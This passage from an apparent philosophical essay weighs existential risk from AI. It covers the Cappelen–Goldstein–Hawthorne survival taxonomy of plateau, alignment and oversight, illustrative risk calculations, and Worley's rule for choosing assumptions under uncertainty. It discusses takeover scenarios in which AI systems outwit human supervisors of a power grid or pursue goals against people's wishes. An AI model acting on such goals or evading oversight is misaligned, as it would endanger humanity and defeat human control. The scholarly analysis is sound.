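Flint's argument still depends on some assumptions about what machines can do. If running a power station for years requires an uncomputable human ability, such as dealing with completely unexpected faults, every powerful system will need at least a few people unless engineers can build that ability into a machine. But a weaker version of the argument would still work. A company that needed ten people instead of ten thousand could become powerful very quickly, and its engineers could improve almost every part of it. The ten people might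 not be much of a safeguard either, because, as Flint points out, people inside a system usually can't influence it or shut it down, just as a court clerk can't abolish the court.

The historical step is less secure. Nuclear weapons fit it well, but greater power also lets people make vaccines and deflect asteroids, and there is only one human history to generalise from. Flint accepts that some increases in power have reduced existential risk, and claims only that they are more likely to raise it by default. His argument largely holds even if the computability premise is false, and it is a good reason for concern, but it does not show how large the risk is.

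### Where progress would have to stop

Even if the premise is true, the program might be intractable, or nobody might be able to find it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this possibility in a taxonomy of ways in which humanity could survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one of these premises is false:

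- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** the systems become extremely powerful, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

"Extremely powerful" here means powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, so the plateau has to lie below that level. Cappelen and colleagues require it to rule out both a system that acts against people's wishes and a system that terrorists use to destroy humanity. It would also have to last for the next few thousand years, the period they consider.

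Many sceptics argue only that AI will never match people completely. If they are right, AI will plateau below full human ability, but it might still be capable enough to be dangerous.

| Where progress stops | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Before AI could do serious harm in anyone's hands | Little |
| Below people at most tasks but above them at some, such as breaking into computers | Misuse, accidents and a rapid growth in some people's power |
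| At the human level | All of the above, and conflict with millions of artificial workers |
| Far above the human level | All of the above, and plans that people cannot follow or stop |

Progress has already passed the level in the first row if breaking into other organisations' computers counts as serious harm. Cappelen and colleagues explain why a plateau at the human level would not be safe either. Millions of human-level systems could run much of the economy and the world's weapons, and competition between them and people could end in humanity's destruction. They also doubt that progress will stop there, because AI systems could help improve AI. The recent results in software and mathematics make the idea of a low plateau harder to defend than it was when they wrote.

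Chalmers finds it implausible that the most intelligent system people can create would happen to be exactly as intelligent as people. Systems that learn by imitating people might have such a limit, because they have nobody better to imitate. But systems can also learn by practising, as chess programs do, without examples from anyone better than people.

The type of obstacle also matters. Suppose someone finds a program that does everything a good scientist does but costs £1 million an hour to run. A government might use it for a few important problems, but a million copies would cost £1 trillion an hour, so nobody would have to worry about being outnumbered. But if the cost halved every two years, it would fall to about £1 an hour within 40 years. High costs would give lasting safety only if they stayed high, for example because the computation grew exponentially with the length of a task,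 as in the claim Aaronson offered to sceptics.

If the obstacle is that nobody can find the program, safety depends on everyone continuing to fail to find it. If the chance that someone succeeds were 1% in each decade, the chance that someone succeeds within a thousand years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Because the program would run on digital computers, its discoverers and anyone who stole it could copy it immediately.

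A plateau might also allow slow damage. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, responds to the taxonomy by distinguishing types of risk. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe the distinction as one between decisive risks, which cause harm all at once, and accumulative risks, which build up gradually. They argue that if relatively weak AI systems caused human extinction over several centuries, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough to cause it.

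This reply is consistent with their definition, but it makes a plateau less reassuring. People could see that AI had stopped improving and still not know whether it had stopped early enough.

### How much doubt about the premise reduces the risk

In the taxonomy, humanity survives if any of the four stories comes true. Suppose each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then

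0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. Someone who is 90% confident of a technical plateau, and agrees with the other figures, gets 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Leonard Dung objects that there may be other ways to survive, so the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have left out much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons why he might not. The list is never complete, but it usually covers most of the probability.

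One can also work out directly how much the computability premise matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the existential risk from AI is 10% if the premise is true. This figure already allows for the chance that the program is intractable or that nobody finds it. Suppose the risk is 2% if the premise is false, because of uncomputable machines, misuse and autonomous weapons. If *c* is the probability that the premise is true, the overall risk is

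10% × *c* + 2% × (1 − *c*).

The risk is 9% + 0.2% = 9.2% for someone who is 90% confident in the premise, and 1% + 1.8% = 2.8% for someone who is 10% confident in it. The sceptic's estimate is about 70% lower, but 2.8% is still very high for a risk of this kind.

The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be without the premise. The last column of the table replaces 2% with 0.1%.

| Confidence in the premise | Overall risk, if 2% without it | Overall risk, if 0.1% without it |
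|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

Sceptics need to consider carefully how dangerous AI would be if the premise were false, though people who are confident in the premise hardly need to. To show that the risk is negligible, sceptics have to argue against the premise and also explain why machines with partial abilities would be safe.

None of these figures is a measurement. The 10% matches Ord's estimate, reported in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) acknowledges that other people's estimates are very different. The 10% in its title comes from asking 241 language models, whose answers probably reflect what people have written, so it does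 not independently support Ord's estimate.

Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. A sceptic about the premise could easily accept this modest conclusion. Doubts about the premise would matter more for what those people should work on. If they expect AI to stay below the human level, for example, they should probably spend more time on misuse and autonomous weapons than on controlling superintelligence.

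### Choosing assumptions under uncertainty

Researchers who are unsure about the premise still have to plan. For assumptions that nobody can yet settle, Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, recommends choosing the one that would do the least harm if it were wrong. He reasons from two kinds of mistake in alignment, the problem of building AI that acts in line with human interests. A false positive is accepting a plan that won't work, and a false negative is rejecting one that would have worked. He thinks a false negative does comparatively little harm because it only delays the benefits of safe AI, whereas a false positive could lead to an existential catastrophe.

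For example, Worley asks whether engineers should assume that there are objective moral facts. If they do, they might build an AI system to discover these facts and use them to settle conflicts between people's values. If there are no such facts, that system may treat an arbitrary moral claim as one. If the engineers leave the question open, the system can still learn about moral facts later, so Worley recommends leaving it open.

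The same method is useful for the computability premise. Suppose a company gives an AI system control of a power grid because it assumes that no program could outwit the grid's human supervisors. If the premise is true, this could be a disastrous mistake. A company that wrongly assumes the opposite might waste money on unnecessary precautions, but little else would go wrong. It is therefore more cautious to assume that the premise is true when deciding how capable an AI system could become.

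But for some safety plans, it is riskier to assume that every capable AI system is computable. A plan that relies on testing an exact copy, or on counting arithmetic operations, may fail for an uncomputable machine. Worley's method favours plans that would work whether or not the premise is true, or at least plans whose designers have checked which answer they depend on, but it does not favour either answer in general.

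Worley assumes that delay does little harm, but if a careful developer rejects a plan that would have worked, a less careful one may build the same kind of AI first. A rule that considered only false positives would also lead developers to reject every plan.

He applies the method where he thinks nobody can adequately assess the probabilities. The laws of physics and the achievements of existing systems are evidence about the computability premise, so its probability can be partly assessed. Someone who thinks the premise is 90% likely to be true should spend less on preparing for uncomputable machines than for ordinary ones, even if a mistake in either case would be equally bad.

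Worley himself departs from the safest assumption on whether advanced AI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't is less risky, because methods that work only on a system's algorithms and behaviour would still function if it turned out to have a mind, whereas methods that try to engage its mind would probably fail if it had none. But Worley recommends assuming that AI will have a mind, because he expects the methods that work without one to fail anyway. He thinks that training on measurements of good behaviour would fail because of Goodhart's law, and that programming good behaviour directly would be too complicated.

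This may be reasonable, but it means that researchers can't choose between the assumptions only by considering how bad it would be to be wrong. They also have to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed, and his own estimate is open to question. His pessimism about programming good behaviour is based on the failure of early hand-coded AI systems, and may not apply to systems that learn.
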